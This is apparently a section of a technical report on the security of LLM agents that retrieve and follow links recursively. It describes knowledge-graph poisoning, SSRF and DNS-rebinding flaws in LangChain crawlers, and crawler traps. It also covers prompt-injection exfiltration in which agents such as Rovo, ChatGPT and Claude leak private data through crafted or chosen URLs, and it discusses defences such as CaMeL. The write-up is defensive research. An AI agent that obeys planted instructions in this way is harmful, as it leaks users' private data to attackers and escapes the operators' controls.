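Some knowledge graphs can be changed through the same connection that agents use to read them. In *Oracle Poisoning*, Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026) studied a graph of a large body of software, with about 42 million nodes and edges that record facts such as which functions call which others. Agents query it through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. All the agents' connections shared one database session that didn't check individual users' rights, so any logged-in user could change the graph.

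This is another confused deputy problem, but here the deputy can write as well as read. An attacker without an account could try to trick a legitimate user into running the command that makes the change. An agent that reads outside documents might also follow a planted instruction to run it, though Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues didn't test that.

In their main scenario, they added three nodes representing functions that receive users' requests, clean the input, and run database commands. Edges showed each function calling the next. The cleaning function didn't exist in the real software. An agent that followed the edges concluded that the software was protected against SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into an input field. In another scenario, the agent recommended a fake package with the version number 99.0.1 as the latest release.

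They then tested nine models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 30 trials each. The models accepted the false claim about the cleaning function in all 269 valid trials. These trials used a tool that returned a fixed reply, but a repeat with a real database gave nearly the same results. The researchers counted six of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 30 answers as acceptance even though they included reservations. Counting those six as non-acceptance lowers that model's rate to 80%.

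The wording of the question had a large effect. In the 269 trials, the researchers asked a yes-or-no question, whether SQL injection was mitigated. When they instead asked three of the models for a general analysis of the function's security, acceptance fell to 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 7% for GPT-5-mini and 55% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The perfect score therefore shows that models will pass on what a database returns when they have no other source and are asked for a yes-or-no answer. People might well do the same, but the study had no human comparison.

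More convincing forgeries also succeeded more often. None of the three models tested on this accepted a function with a suspicious name such as "hack_sanitize_v2". They accepted functions with a reasonable name but another warning sign, such as the wrong file extension, in 15% to 32% of trials, and always accepted functions with correct naming and a reference to a well-known security standard. They were much less likely to accept planted data that was itself obviously dangerous, and accepted openly insecure code as a pattern to copy in at most 20% of trials.

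The attacker can also alter a genuine node. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues marked an existing function as safe and as reviewed by the security team. Three models accepted these claims in 97% to 100% of trials, even when they could compare the function's old and new records. Software changes all the time, so the models treated the difference as an ordinary update. Comparing records worked better against invented nodes, because a function with no earlier record looked suspicious.

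Telling the models to verify every tool's output had no measurable effect. Asking them afterwards to reconsider whether the data might be unreliable made them doubt genuine data exactly as often as false data. The simplest remedy is to make the agents' connection to the graph read-only, which prevents changes through that connection but not through the software that builds the graph.

Letting the agent search the source code as well as the graph also helped. Three models were tested this way, and when the search showed that the cleaning function didn't exist, two never accepted the false claim and the third accepted it in two of eight trials. An attacker could add a matching function to the source code, but would have to get it past code review.

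## Can links send a crawler to forbidden addresses or keep it running forever?

Most of the attacks so far depend on what a model does with the text it reads, but the software that follows links can also cause harm before any model reads the page. A crawler, the program that collects linked pages for an index, requests every linked address that its code doesn't reject. Anyone who can add a link to a page can therefore send the crawler to a machine they can't reach themselves, or give it more pages than it can ever finish.

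### Requests from inside the network

Server-side request forgery (SSRF) means making a server request an address that the attacker chose. Aqua Security's *CVE-2024-0243* (2024) reproduces the standard definition, in which a server retrieves the contents of a web address without sufficiently ensuring that the request goes to the expected destination.

Suppose the pump assistant's operator runs a crawler on the company network to index an engineering forum, and a stranger posts a link there labelled "K7 price list" that leads to 10.0.0.5. Any organisation can use addresses that begin with 10 for its own machines, but the public internet doesn't carry traffic to them, so the stranger can't reach the company by opening the link at home. The crawler's request comes from inside the company and may reach a stock database or a printer's control page. Such services often require no password because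 their owners assume that only staff can connect.

A link could lead to 127.0.0.1, or localhost, which would make the crawler contact other programs on its own machine. On a rented cloud server, 169.254.169.254 usually leads to a metadata service, which gives programs on that server information about it, sometimes including temporary keys to the company's cloud account. Some of these services reject requests without a special header, which a link can't add, so the crawler won't always obtain keys.

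The request alone can do damage if an internal service treats it as a command. The reply is also a risk because the crawler saves it as a document. Part of the stock database could then appear in answers to anyone allowed to question the assistant, though a stranger without that access might never see the reply.

### How LangChain's crawler left its starting site

LangChain loads linked pages with a crawler called RecursiveUrlLoader, which has Python and JavaScript versions. By default, it should follow only links within the site where it starts, but both versions have failed to enforce this.

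GCVE's *CVE-2024-0243* (2024), a record in a public database of software flaws, describes the Python flaw. In its example, the crawler starts at example.com with the rule switched on. An attacker who controls the content there adds a link to a file on example.completely.different, a separate site, and the crawler downloads the file. The record doesn't include the cause, but the crawler may have compared only the opening characters of the addresses, since "example.completely.different" begins with "example.com". LangChain fixed the flaw in version 0.1.0.

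Two years later, the JavaScript version turned out to have this weakness. According to the GitHub advisory in Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-26019*, it checked whether the text of one address started with the text of another. The crawler therefore accepted example.com.attacker.com as part of example.com, even though whoever owns attacker.com can create that name.

OSV's *CVE-2026-26019* (2026) dates the disclosure to 11 February and lists versions before 1.1.14 as vulnerable. The repaired version compares origins, so the scheme (such as HTTP or HTTPS), host name and port must all match. The table shows how the two comparisons treat links when the crawler starts at https://example.com.

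| Where the link leads | Same opening characters | Same origin |
|---|---|---|
| example.com/manual | Yes | Yes |
| example.completely.different | Yes | No |
| example.com.attacker.com | Yes | No |
| example.com on port 8443 | Yes | No |
| example.com/manual over unencrypted HTTP | No | No |

The port matters because one machine can run several programs, each listening on its own port. The public website might use the usual port while an administration page uses 8443.

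The old JavaScript version also didn't check for private addresses. With the same-site rule on, a direct link to the metadata service at 169.254.169.254 should have failed even the faulty comparison, since it doesn't begin with the starting address. But an attacker could link to example.com.attacker.com and have that server redirect the crawler to the metadata service. If the developer had turned the rule off, a direct link would have worked.

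Version 1.1.14 checks every address before requesting it. It blocks metadata services, localhost and the private ranges, which include addresses beginning with 10, 192.168, or 172.16 through 172.31. It also blocks the equivalent addresses in IPv6, the newer numbering system. It allows only HTTP and HTTPS, which rules out schemes such as one that opens a file on the crawler's disk. Developers can't override the block on metadata services.

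The same weakness can affect systems that fetch pages when a user asks a question. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1516* (2026) describes an SSRF flaw in LangChain's Web Research Retriever, which searches the web and loads the results. The retriever did not restrict its requests to addresses on the public internet.

The rule that keeps the crawler on one site has limits even when the comparison is correct. LangChain gives the example of one host that holds both Alice's and Bob's websites. A link on Alice's site can make the crawler send a harmful request to Bob's, and the rule allows this because the host is the same. The rule would also prevent the pump assistant from fetching bulletin 14 from the supplier's website. An operator who needs such references has to turn the rule off or list the permitted sites. With the rule off, only the private-address check keeps the crawler from following links to internal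 machines.

### Redirects and name lookups

A server can answer a request with a redirect, which tells the crawler to request a different address. The repaired JavaScript crawler checked the address in the link but followed redirects automatically. An attacker could therefore supply a public address that passed the check and redirected to a private one. OSV's *GHSA-mphv-75cg-56wg* (2026) disclosed this flaw, CVE-2026-27795, two weeks after the first.

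When the same-site rule is on, the redirect has to start on the permitted site. Many sites unintentionally provide one because they route outgoing links through their own address, which redirects to any destination the link specifies. A link of this kind in a forum post could send the crawler from the forum to the metadata service.

Version 1.1.18 turns off automatic redirects, applies the private-address check to each new destination, and limits how many redirects it will follow. The advisory doesn't mention repeating the same-site comparison, so a redirect may still take the crawler to another public site. *CVE-2026-27795*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes the flaw as present "prior to version 1.1.8", though it also names 1.1.18 as the repaired version. OSV lists all versions up to 1.1.17 as affected. An operator running 1.1.15 who relied on the 1.1.8 figure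 would wrongly think the crawler was safe.

Developers have repeated the mistake elsewhere. NVD's *CVE-2026-41481* (2026) describes a LangChain tool that splits web pages into chunks. It checked the first address but followed redirects without checking them, and returned the result as documents. In LangChain's source code, version 0.3 of the Python crawler also follows redirects by default without checking where they lead.

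Host names need their own check because a crawler must look up a name to get the numerical address it will connect to. The owner of a domain decides which address that lookup returns. A harmless-looking name can therefore lead to 10.0.0.5, and a check that only reads the name would miss this. Looking up the name and checking the result still leaves a gap if the program then looks it up again:

1. The crawler looks up a name that the attacker owns and receives a public address.
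2. The address passes the check.
3. The crawler looks up the name a second time to fetch the page, and the attacker's name server now returns 10.0.0.5.
4. The crawler sends its request to the internal machine.

Security researchers call this DNS rebinding. GCVE's *GHSA-R7W7-9XR2-QQ2R* (2026) reports it in a LangChain function that downloads images to measure their dimensions. The fixed version looks up the name once, checks every address returned, connects only to a checked address, and refuses redirects. The harm was limited because the function never returned the downloaded content. At most, an attacker could use delays and errors to infer whether an internal machine existed. A crawler with the same flaw would be more dangerous because it saves the text it downloads.

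Programmers have got several of these checks wrong, so the network should also block the crawler's access to internal services. Docker Scout and LangChain both recommend running the crawler where it can't reach them. This works even if the crawler's code has another undiscovered flaw. If a crawler needs to index an internal wiki, the operator can allow that one private address and block the rest.

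### Why one flaw scored both 3.7 and 8.1

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System rates flaws from 0 to 10, based on an assessor's answers to a fixed set of questions. Huntr, a site that pays researchers to report flaws, gave the Python crawler's flaw 3.7 (low), while the National Vulnerability Database gave it 8.1 (high). GCVE's record contains both sets of answers.

| Question | huntr | National Vulnerability Database |
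|---|---|---|
| Where must the attacker act from? | The local machine | Anywhere on the network |
| How difficult is the attack? | Difficult | Difficult |
| What access rights does the attacker need? | High | None |
| Must another person do something? | Yes | No |
| Does the harm spread beyond the flawed software? | Yes | No |
| Loss of confidentiality | Low | High |
| Unauthorised changes to data | Low | High |
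| Loss of service | None | High |

The record doesn't include reasons for the answers. Most of the gap comes from the last three rows. The impact score rises from 2.7 to 5.9, and the ease-of-attack score from 0.6 to 2.2.

The higher rating seems more accurate about access, because an attacker can publish a web page without having access to the crawler's machine or an account on it. The lower rating fits the published example, in which the crawler only downloads a file from another site, which seems unlikely to cause a serious loss of service. But if the crawler could also reach a metadata service that gave out keys, an attacker might be able to steal data, change it and shut systems down. The severity therefore depends heavily on where the operator runs the crawler, and a single score can't reflect that.

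The redirect flaw's severity scores show a similar gap. GitHub scored it 4.1, while *CVE-2026-27795*, a page on the aggregator cve.yack.one, lists 7.4 and credits that score to the National Vulnerability Database. The two assessments differ only on whether the attacker needs an account and how much confidential information the crawler could expose.

These differences can affect which flaws a company repairs. The OSV database lists the Python flaw at 3.7 in *GHSA-h9j7-5xvc-qhg5* (2024) and at 8.1 in *CVE-2024-0243*. A team that urgently repairs only flaws rated high would postpone this repair if it relied on the first record, but not if it relied on the second.

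Neither score measures how likely an attack is. GCVE's record includes a separate forecast, which in July 2026 put the chance of attempts to exploit the Python flaw within 30 days at about 0.5%. In 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA noted a public demonstration of the flaw, but not active attacks. The crawler advisories describe what an attacker could do and report no break-ins.

### When the pages never run out

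A crawler that stays on permitted addresses can still run out of time, memory or money. If every page has ten links to new pages and the crawler follows them to a depth of five, it will fetch 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 + 100,000 = 111,111 pages from one starting page. At one page per second, the crawl takes almost 31 hours.

LangChain's Python crawler counts the starting page as a level, so a developer would have to set its depth to six to get this result. The default depth of two covers only the starting page and the pages it links to, but version 0.3 sets no limit on total pages or total time. If an attacker put 100,000 links on the starting page, the crawler would try to fetch them all without exceeding the default depth.

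The crawler keeps a list of addresses it has visited, which stops it from looping between the same pages. The list doesn't help when a site generates a new address for every link. A hostile parts catalogue could add a random number to each address and serve a slightly different page every time. Ordinary sites can cause the same problem by accident, for instance with a calendar that always links to the next month.

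In the ordinary mode, the crawler's ten-second timeout limits only how long the server can go without sending data, so a server that sends a few characters every nine seconds never triggers it. The endless page that Google found in its search for planted instructions could hold the crawler indefinitely in this mode, because the crawler waits for the whole reply before it looks for links. In the asynchronous mode, which fetches several pages at once, the ten seconds apply to the entire request.

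A page limit should count the crawler's requests, including failed ones, rather than the documents it returns. In the ordinary mode, the crawler returns documents one at a time, so a developer can easily stop it after 500. But when set to keep only a page's text, it returns nothing for a page without text and still follows that page's links. A site made of blank pages full of links could therefore keep the crawler busy without it ever returning 500 documents.

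### Loaders that crashed

Some crawlers crash instead of running forever. They use a function that calls itself for each linked page, and each call waits for the next one to finish. By default, Python stops a program when about 1,000 calls are unfinished, so a long enough chain of links can crash it.

NVD's *CVE-2025-1752* (2025) describes this flaw in a LlamaIndex web reader, which had a maximum depth setting but didn't implement it properly. An attacker could make the reader call itself until the Python process crashed. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-1752* (2025), from Spain's cybersecurity institute, gives the flaw a score of 7.5. A developer could have set a sensible depth and assumed the limit worked. The only way to be sure is to test the setting on a site with more levels than it allows.

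The National Vulnerability Database (NVD)'s *CVE-2024-2965* describes a flaw in a LangChain program that reads sitemaps, the files in which websites list their pages. A sitemap can also list other sitemaps, and if one listed itself, the program opened it repeatedly until the program crashed. According to GitLab's *CVE-2024-2965* (2024), the flaw affects versions of the langchain-community package below 0.2.5, although NVD's description refers to all versions.

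Keeping a list of visited addresses would prevent a crawler from looping on a sitemap that lists itself. The crawler could still follow an endless series of new sitemaps, each listing the next, unless it had a limit on depth or on the total number of files. Replacing the self-calling function with a queue, as in the pseudocode in the first section, avoids a crash from too many nested calls. Without a limit, though, the program would keep working through the queue until it ran out of memory or somebody stopped it.

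A crash also affects everything else in the same process. If the sitemap reader runs inside the program that answers the maintenance engineers' questions, one bad sitemap can take the assistant offline for all of them. Running the crawler as a separate process lets the assistant keep working when the crawler crashes.

### Traps that websites build on purpose

Some website owners want to trap crawlers, and in March 2025 Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, introduced a tool for doing so. Cloudflare's *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) reports that AI crawlers were sending its network more than 50 billion requests a day, just under 1% of the total. Blocking unwanted crawlers alerted their operators, who could then change tactics, so Cloudflare decided to waste the crawlers' time instead.

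Site owners choose whether to turn on Cloudflare's AI Labyrinth. An AI model writes the decoy pages in advance, on subjects unrelated to the site. When Cloudflare suspects that a visitor is an unauthorised crawler, it adds hidden links that lead to these pages. People can't see the links, and Cloudflare assumes any visitor who goes four links deep is very likely to be a bot. It then adds what it learns about the crawler to its detection system.

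The tool targets crawlers that ignore a site's instructions. The hidden links carry "nofollow" tags, according to Cloudflare's *AI Labyrinth*, so a crawler that obeys those tags should avoid them. A well-meaning RAG operator could still get caught by using LangChain's Python crawler, which in version 0.3 starts fetching pages without reading robots.txt, the file that tells crawlers which pages to avoid.

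Cloudflare's decoy pages would waste a RAG crawler's time and fill the system's index with irrelevant text. This text is less harmful than poisoned text because Cloudflare tries to keep it factually correct. The crawler could also lose access to genuine pages on other sites that use Cloudflare's bot detection. Cloudflare's announcement includes no measurements of how much time or money crawlers lose in the labyrinth.

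### Limits on pages, time and cost

Each of these problems needs a different limit:

| What the crawler meets | What stops it | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A page or sitemap that links to itself | A list of visited addresses | A timeout on each request |
| A chain of new pages, each linking to the next | A depth limit or a total page limit | A list of visited addresses |
| Ten new links on every page, as in a crawler trap | A total page limit | A depth limit of five, which allows 111,111 pages |
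| 100,000 links on one page | A total page limit or a cap on links per page | A depth limit |
| A page that never ends | A limit on the size or duration of each download | A total page limit |
| Redirects that never end | A redirect limit | A page limit that ignores redirects |
| Thousands of slow pages | A limit on total time | A timeout on each request |

A crawl can download a very large total even when each download is limited. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2562* describes an earlier fix to LangChain's image function, which added a maximum size of 50 megabytes and a timeout of five seconds. These limits are reasonable for one image, but across 111,111 pages they would allow about 5.6 terabytes of downloads and more than six days of waiting. The crawler therefore needs an overall limit on each resource, such as data and time, and should check what remains before every request.

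The system needs a separate budget for cost because pages vary so much in length. If each of the 111,111 pages contained 2,000 tokens (the word fragments by which model providers usually charge), the system would have to embed 222 million tokens. Building an index incurs this cost once per crawl, but following links at question time could incur it again for every question that leads to the trap. An agent may cost even more because the model also has to read the pages.

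A page limit for each question doesn't cap how many pages one user can make the system fetch in total. If the system allows 65 pages per question, a user who asks 1,000 questions can make it fetch 65,000. Limits per user and per day prevent this.

Operators can base the total page limit on the size of the source. If the pump manufacturer's documentation has about 400 pages, a limit of 1,000 leaves room for growth and soon stops a crawler caught in a trap. When the crawler reaches a limit, it should keep what it has collected and report that it stopped, so that nobody mistakes a partial index for a complete one.

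In its ordinary mode, LangChain's Python crawler follows the first link as deep as it can before it tries the second. If the first link leads to a trap, the crawler can use up its whole budget there before it tries the link to bulletin 14. Dividing the budget among the links on the starting page prevents this, just as dividing it among seeds does.

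## Can following a link leak private data?

A system that holds private data can leak it through the address of a page it opens on the public web. To open the page, the system has to send that address to a server, and whoever runs the server can record it. Requests to internal machines, by contrast, are dangerous mainly because of what the crawler can reach.

### A request is also a message

Suppose the pump assistant opens the supplier's page at example.com/bulletin-14. The server's log will record the request for bulletin 14, the time and the network it came from. If the assistant instead requests example.com/bulletin-14?site=Leeds&fault=seal, the log will also contain the plant's location and the fault. Many servers ignore these added parameters and return the usual page, so nothing looks wrong. Anthropic warns developers that website publishers may keep any parameters in the addresses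 that Claude fetches.

The risk is greatest when the system opens links at question time, after the model has read the question and perhaps some private documents. Following links while building the index can't reveal a user's question, because nobody has asked one yet. Searching a stored index sends nothing to the people who wrote the documents. If other companies run the embedding model or the language model, they receive the question, but an attacker who planted a document doesn't.

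A leak of this kind needs three things:

- private data in the model's context
- hostile content in the same context
- a way to send requests out

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". The private data might be the engineer's question, a stored memory of earlier conversations, an internal fault report, or another tenant's document that reached the prompt through a shared graph. Recursive retrieval from the open web supplies the other two conditions, since it reads strangers' pages and sends requests to addresses found there. Data can also leak without a page request. In an earlier post, Willison described an Atlassian tool that could post replies on public issues, where an attacker could read them.

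### Data in the address

The simplest method is to instruct the model to add private data to an address on the attacker's server and then open that address. Lan, Kaul and colleagues tested this in *Silent Egress* (2026) with an agent using a small Qwen model (7 billion parameters). The user asked for a summary of a web page, and the system automatically loaded the page's title, description and text into the model's context. The attacker had hidden an instruction in this material, for example in the description, which people don't normally see.

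The agent sent out private data in about 89% of 480 runs. Checks on the agent's final answer missed 95% of the successful attacks, because the answer could still be a good summary. Splitting the data across several requests cut the amount in any single request by 73% and got past simple filters that inspect requests one at a time.

The 89% figure comes from an easy target, because the researchers put the private data directly in the context and gave the model a minimal system prompt. Larger models may also resist instructions this blunt. The finding about the final answer should apply more widely, since a request made during retrieval doesn't have to leave a trace in what the user reads.

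### A leak from Atlassian Rovo

Atlassian makes Jira, which companies use to track tasks, and Confluence, which they use for internal documents. Its AI agent, Rovo, can search both. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes how the security company got Rovo to send their contents to an outside server:

1. A user uploads a file called "Backlog Guide" to Rovo. The file contains a hidden instruction.
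2. The user asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets, and Rovo searches Jira and Confluence for relevant material.
3. Following the hidden instruction, Rovo adds text from the tickets and documents to an address on the attacker's website.
4. Rovo opens the address with its page-retrieval tool, which doesn't check whether the agent made up the address itself.
5. The attacker reads the tickets and documents in the website's log. The user sees only Rovo's suggestions for the tickets.

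A check when the hostile file was uploaded would have found no private data to steal, because the user's ordinary request brought in the tickets later.

Turning off web search for the whole organisation didn't stop the attack, because Rovo still had the tool that opens web pages. An administrator who used this setting could reasonably have believed that Rovo no longer contacted outside sites.

PromptArmor calls the attack "zero-click". The Hacker News (2026) objects that the user still has to expose Rovo to the poisoned content and ask it to do something, and that "zero-click" means only that nobody has to approve the outgoing request. PromptArmor demonstrated the attack with an uploaded file, not a document Rovo found by following a reference, but says the instruction could also come from a support ticket, a web page or a connected service. The demonstration shows that the leak was possible,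 but PromptArmor gives no success rate.

PromptArmor reported the problem to Atlassian on 23 May 2026. PromptArmor says that Atlassian assigned a case number but then sent nothing further for more than two months despite several reminders, and that Rovo was still vulnerable when PromptArmor published. This flaw is different from RovoBlast, in which an attacker's link planted instructions in a user's Rovo session. Atlassian has fixed RovoBlast, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover RovoBlast Vulnerability in Atlassian AI Assistant*.

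### Data in the choice of address

Forbidding the model to alter addresses would have blocked the Rovo attack, but a model can also leak private data by choosing which unaltered address to open. Suppose a hostile page has ten links, numbered 0 to 9, and an instruction to open the one that matches the last digit of the user's phone number. The model opens an address exactly as the attacker wrote it, and the attacker learns the digit by seeing which link was opened.

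If there are N links and the model opens one, the choice carries at most log₂ N bits. For ten links, that is log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. A series of k choices carries up to k log₂ N bits, so a ten-digit phone number, which contains about 33.2 bits, needs the following number of requests:

| Prepared links | Most bits per request | Requests for a ten-digit number |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 34 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 10 |
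| 36 | 5.2 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 4 |

These figures assume that the model follows a complicated code without mistakes, which becomes less likely as the number of links grows.

Recursion helps the attacker because every page can supply the links for the next choice. The crawler trap in the previous section has ten links on every page, so it has 100,000 pages at a depth of five. A model that follows one path to that depth has picked one of those pages and so revealed up to five digits of private data. If each page has b links, a limit of D hops caps the leak along one path at D log₂ b bits.

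The choice of link reveals nothing about private data if it doesn't depend on that data. A crawler that opens every link, or always opens the first one, makes the same choices whatever the engineer has asked. A retriever that picks the link most similar to the question reveals something about the question, even if nobody has planted an instruction. If the supplier's page has separate links for seal failures, prices and recalls, the supplier can tell roughly what the engineer wanted to know from which link the retriever opens.

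Leaking data through prepared links is slower than putting it in the address. A 10,000-character contract would take about 50 requests at 200 characters per address, but 10,000 requests at one character each. The slower method suits names and passwords. It also suits yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company plans to close a factory, because the answer is a single bit.

### Leaks from ChatGPT and Claude

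Security researchers have used both methods on ChatGPT. Radware's *ShadowLeak* (2025) describes an attack on users who had connected ChatGPT to Gmail and allowed it to browse. The attacker sent the user an email with hidden instructions, and ChatGPT leaked private data when the user gave it an ordinary task. The data left from OpenAI's servers, so monitoring the user's network wouldn't have caught it. According to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025), Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025 and OpenAI patched it in early August.

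OpenAI responded to attacks of this type by stopping ChatGPT from altering addresses. In Radware's follow-up attack, *ZombieAgent*, the attacker supplied a separate address for every letter and digit, and ChatGPT spelled out the private data by opening the matching addresses in order. Radware reported the attack on 26 September 2025. The service that handles such reports for OpenAI reproduced it four days later, and OpenAI fixed the flaw on 16 December.

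The idea was already known. Imperva's *From ChatBot To SpyBot* describes the same use of one fixed address per character, and the security blog Embrace The Red had explained it in 2023.

Tenable, another security company, found a version that used links in ChatGPT's replies. ChatGPT checked links and images before showing them, but always accepted bing.com addresses. Bing gives every page in its index a bing.com address that redirects to the page. Because nobody can add data to that address, the researchers got one page indexed for each letter. When ChatGPT displayed images from those addresses in sequence, the requests spelled out private data.

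Tenable reported this bypass in December 2024, and Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) lists it as unresolved. In November 2025, *HackedGPT* reported that Tenable had worked with OpenAI to fix some of the seven vulnerabilities it had found, but that several attacks still worked on GPT-5.

Tenable also got around a separation that should have removed one of the three conditions. ChatGPT used a second model to open pages, and that model couldn't see the user's memories. A hostile page could still make the second model include an instruction in its reply. ChatGPT treated the reply as part of the conversation and followed the instruction the next time the user wrote. The separation therefore protects the data only if the first model doesn't follow instructions passed on by the second.

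The rule for Claude's fetch tool had a similar weakness because it allowed links found on fetched pages. Willison (2025) noted in September that this made the rule weaker than one that allowed only addresses from the user's own messages. In July 2026, Ayush Paul demonstrated the weakness with a fake coffee shop website whose nested links led Claude to spell out information about the user letter by letter. Willison reports that Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. The site showed its instructions only to Claude, so a person who checked the link would have seen an ordinary page.

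In *The Read-Only Lie*, dyb points out that Anthropic had restricted Claude to reading pages, with no ability to submit forms. This restriction didn't stop the attack, which used only requests to read pages.

These were all demonstrations by researchers, several of whom work for companies that sell security products. They show that the leaks were possible in widely used products, but not that criminals used the attacks or how often the attacks would succeed.

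### Which addresses may a system open?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both responded with rules about addresses. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) rejects a simple list of trusted sites, partly because a trusted site can redirect a request elsewhere, as Bing did in Tenable's attack. OpenAI instead checks whether its own web crawler has already seen the exact address. The crawler has no access to users' conversations, so an address it found independently is unlikely to contain a particular user's data. If the crawler has seen the address, the agent can open it automatically. Otherwise, the agent looks for another source, or the user sees a warning and decides whether to open it.

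This rule works well against data in the address, because the crawler would have had no reason to see the version of bulletin 14's address that includes the Leeds plant and its fault. But it doesn't stop an attacker from publishing a page for each letter and waiting for the crawler to find them. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* reports that OpenAI's technical paper acknowledges this gap. An attacker with a large blog may already have the 36 indexed pages needed for the letters and digits, and could use thousands of pages to send more data with each request. Still, the attacker can no longer generate new links for each victim, as Paul's site did.

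Embrace The Red suggests storing each page for a few minutes, or not letting an agent open the same address twice in a session. An attacker using one page per letter then couldn't spell "Leeds", which needs the letter E twice. But the maximum leak falls only from 25.8 bits to 25.4, because five requests among 36 pages allow 36⁵ ≈ 60 million sequences with repeats and 36 × 35 × 34 × 33 × 32 ≈ 45 million without. To leak that much without repeats, the attacker would need a more complicated code, and the model would have to apply it correctly.

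OpenAI also asks users to judge some requests. OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes a check for information from the conversation that is about to be sent to a third party. The system either blocks the request or shows the user the information and asks them to confirm. The check covers OpenAI's Atlas browser and its research agent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links* explains that if a website does not allow OpenAI to catalogue it, ChatGPT asks the user to confirm every link to that site. A user who would recognise a home address in a link has little reason to object to one that ends in a single letter.

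Anthropic fixed the flaw that Paul exploited by stopping Claude from opening links found on fetched pages. According to Willison, Claude can open only addresses that the user has entered or its search tool has returned. An attacker would now have to get the prepared pages into the search results, and Claude's choice among ten results could still leak up to 3.3 bits of information.

The fix also blocks an ordinary form of recursive retrieval. Claude could read the pump manual but couldn't follow the manual's link to bulletin 14. It would have to search for the bulletin, which might return a different document, or ask the engineer for the address. Willison's account concerns Claude's chat service, so developers who use the fetch tool in their own products should check whether it still opens links on fetched pages, as Anthropic's documentation allowed before the change.

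Under another exception in that documentation, Claude can open addresses returned by a developer's own tools, though not those produced by Anthropic's code-running tools. If a developer's tool repeats text that the model has written, an address constructed by the model could come back as a tool result and pass the check, allowing the kind of leak the rule was meant to prevent.

| Rule | Data in the address | Choice among prepared addresses |
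|---|---|---|
| No check, as in Rovo when PromptArmor tested it | Open | Open |
| The model can't alter addresses, as in ChatGPT before ZombieAgent | Blocked | Open, as Radware showed |
| Only addresses already in the conversation, including links on fetched pages | Blocked, unless a tool repeats the model's text | Open, as Paul showed |
| Only addresses from the user or from search results | Blocked | Limited to pages that appear in the results |
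| Only addresses that an independent crawler has seen | Blocked in nearly all cases | Limited to pages that the crawler has indexed |

A limit on the number of fetches reduces how much data either channel can leak. With 1,000 prepared pages and a limit of five fetches, the choice of pages could reveal about 50 bits, or 15 digits, which is enough for a phone number but not for a long contract.

### Leaks when the answer appears on screen

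A system that never follows a link can still leak data when it displays an answer. If the answer includes an image written in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, many chat programs display it, and the user's browser automatically requests the image from its address. A planted instruction can make the model put private data in that address, so the browser's request sends the data to the server there.

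EchoLeak, a Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw disclosed in 2025, worked this way, according to trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data*. This type of leak doesn't need recursion, because one search could return both the hostile document and the private one, and the model could combine them in a single answer. Rovo also displays such images, although PromptArmor didn't demonstrate a full attack that used them.

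The remedy is different because the request comes from the program that displays the answer. Blocking external images in that program stops the request, which is roughly what Microsoft did for Bing Chat in May 2023, according to Embrace The Red. Checking the answer before it is displayed can also help, since the suspicious address is in the text. Neither measure would have stopped the main Rovo attack, in which the data left before the user saw an answer.

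Messaging apps can cause the same leak with ordinary links. Slack and Telegram open links in messages to show a preview, so if an agent replies with a link that contains private data, the preview can send the data out before anybody clicks. PromptArmor's *Threat Intelligence* found that OpenClaw, an AI agent that people can message through such apps, was exposed by default on Telegram. An operator who has restricted the agent's own requests would still have to turn off previews in the app.

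## Which defences hold over several steps?

Address rules and blocked previews close some routes for leaking data, but a page that passes those rules can still contain a false interval or an instruction. Researchers have proposed many defences against these harms, but most are designed for a single search. In recursive retrieval, a defence has to keep working after a hostile document has determined what the system reads next.

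A defence that only makes each attack less likely to succeed gives less protection as the attacker makes more attempts. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of Claude Opus 4.5 as a coding agent, in which attacks through planted text succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Independent attempts would have succeeded 38% of the time with ten and 99% with a hundred, so repetition helped less than it might have. The single-attempt rate is still a poor guide to what a persistent attacker can achieve. A fixed web page can't adapt its attacks as the testers could, but a hostile site that generates a new page for every link can make many attempts in one search.

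### Separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, doesn't rely on a model to recognise attacks. It keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. It never sees the documents.
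2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls, such as searches and page requests.
3. When the program needs something from a document, the interpreter gives the text to a second model, which has no tools. This reading model returns a value, such as a name or an address, and the interpreter stores it in a variable.
4. The interpreter labels every value with the sources it came from and the people who may read it.
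5. Before each tool call, a policy function checks the tool, the values passed to it and their labels, then allows or refuses the call.

A hostile document can make the reading model return a wrong value, but it can't add a tool call to the program written from the user's request. In the attack on Atlassian's Rovo, for example, the user only asked for some tickets to be organised, and a program written for that would not have needed to open an outside web page.

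The labels address cases where a correct program receives a bad value. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, the program reads the messages in a chat channel, has the reading model extract Bob's email address, and sends a meeting reminder there. Anyone who can post in the channel could try to make the model return a different address. The program would then run as written and send the reminder to the wrong person, unless a policy refused recipients taken from untrusted text. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which models CaMeL in a formal language, includes a similar case in which the extracted address keeps its untrusted label.

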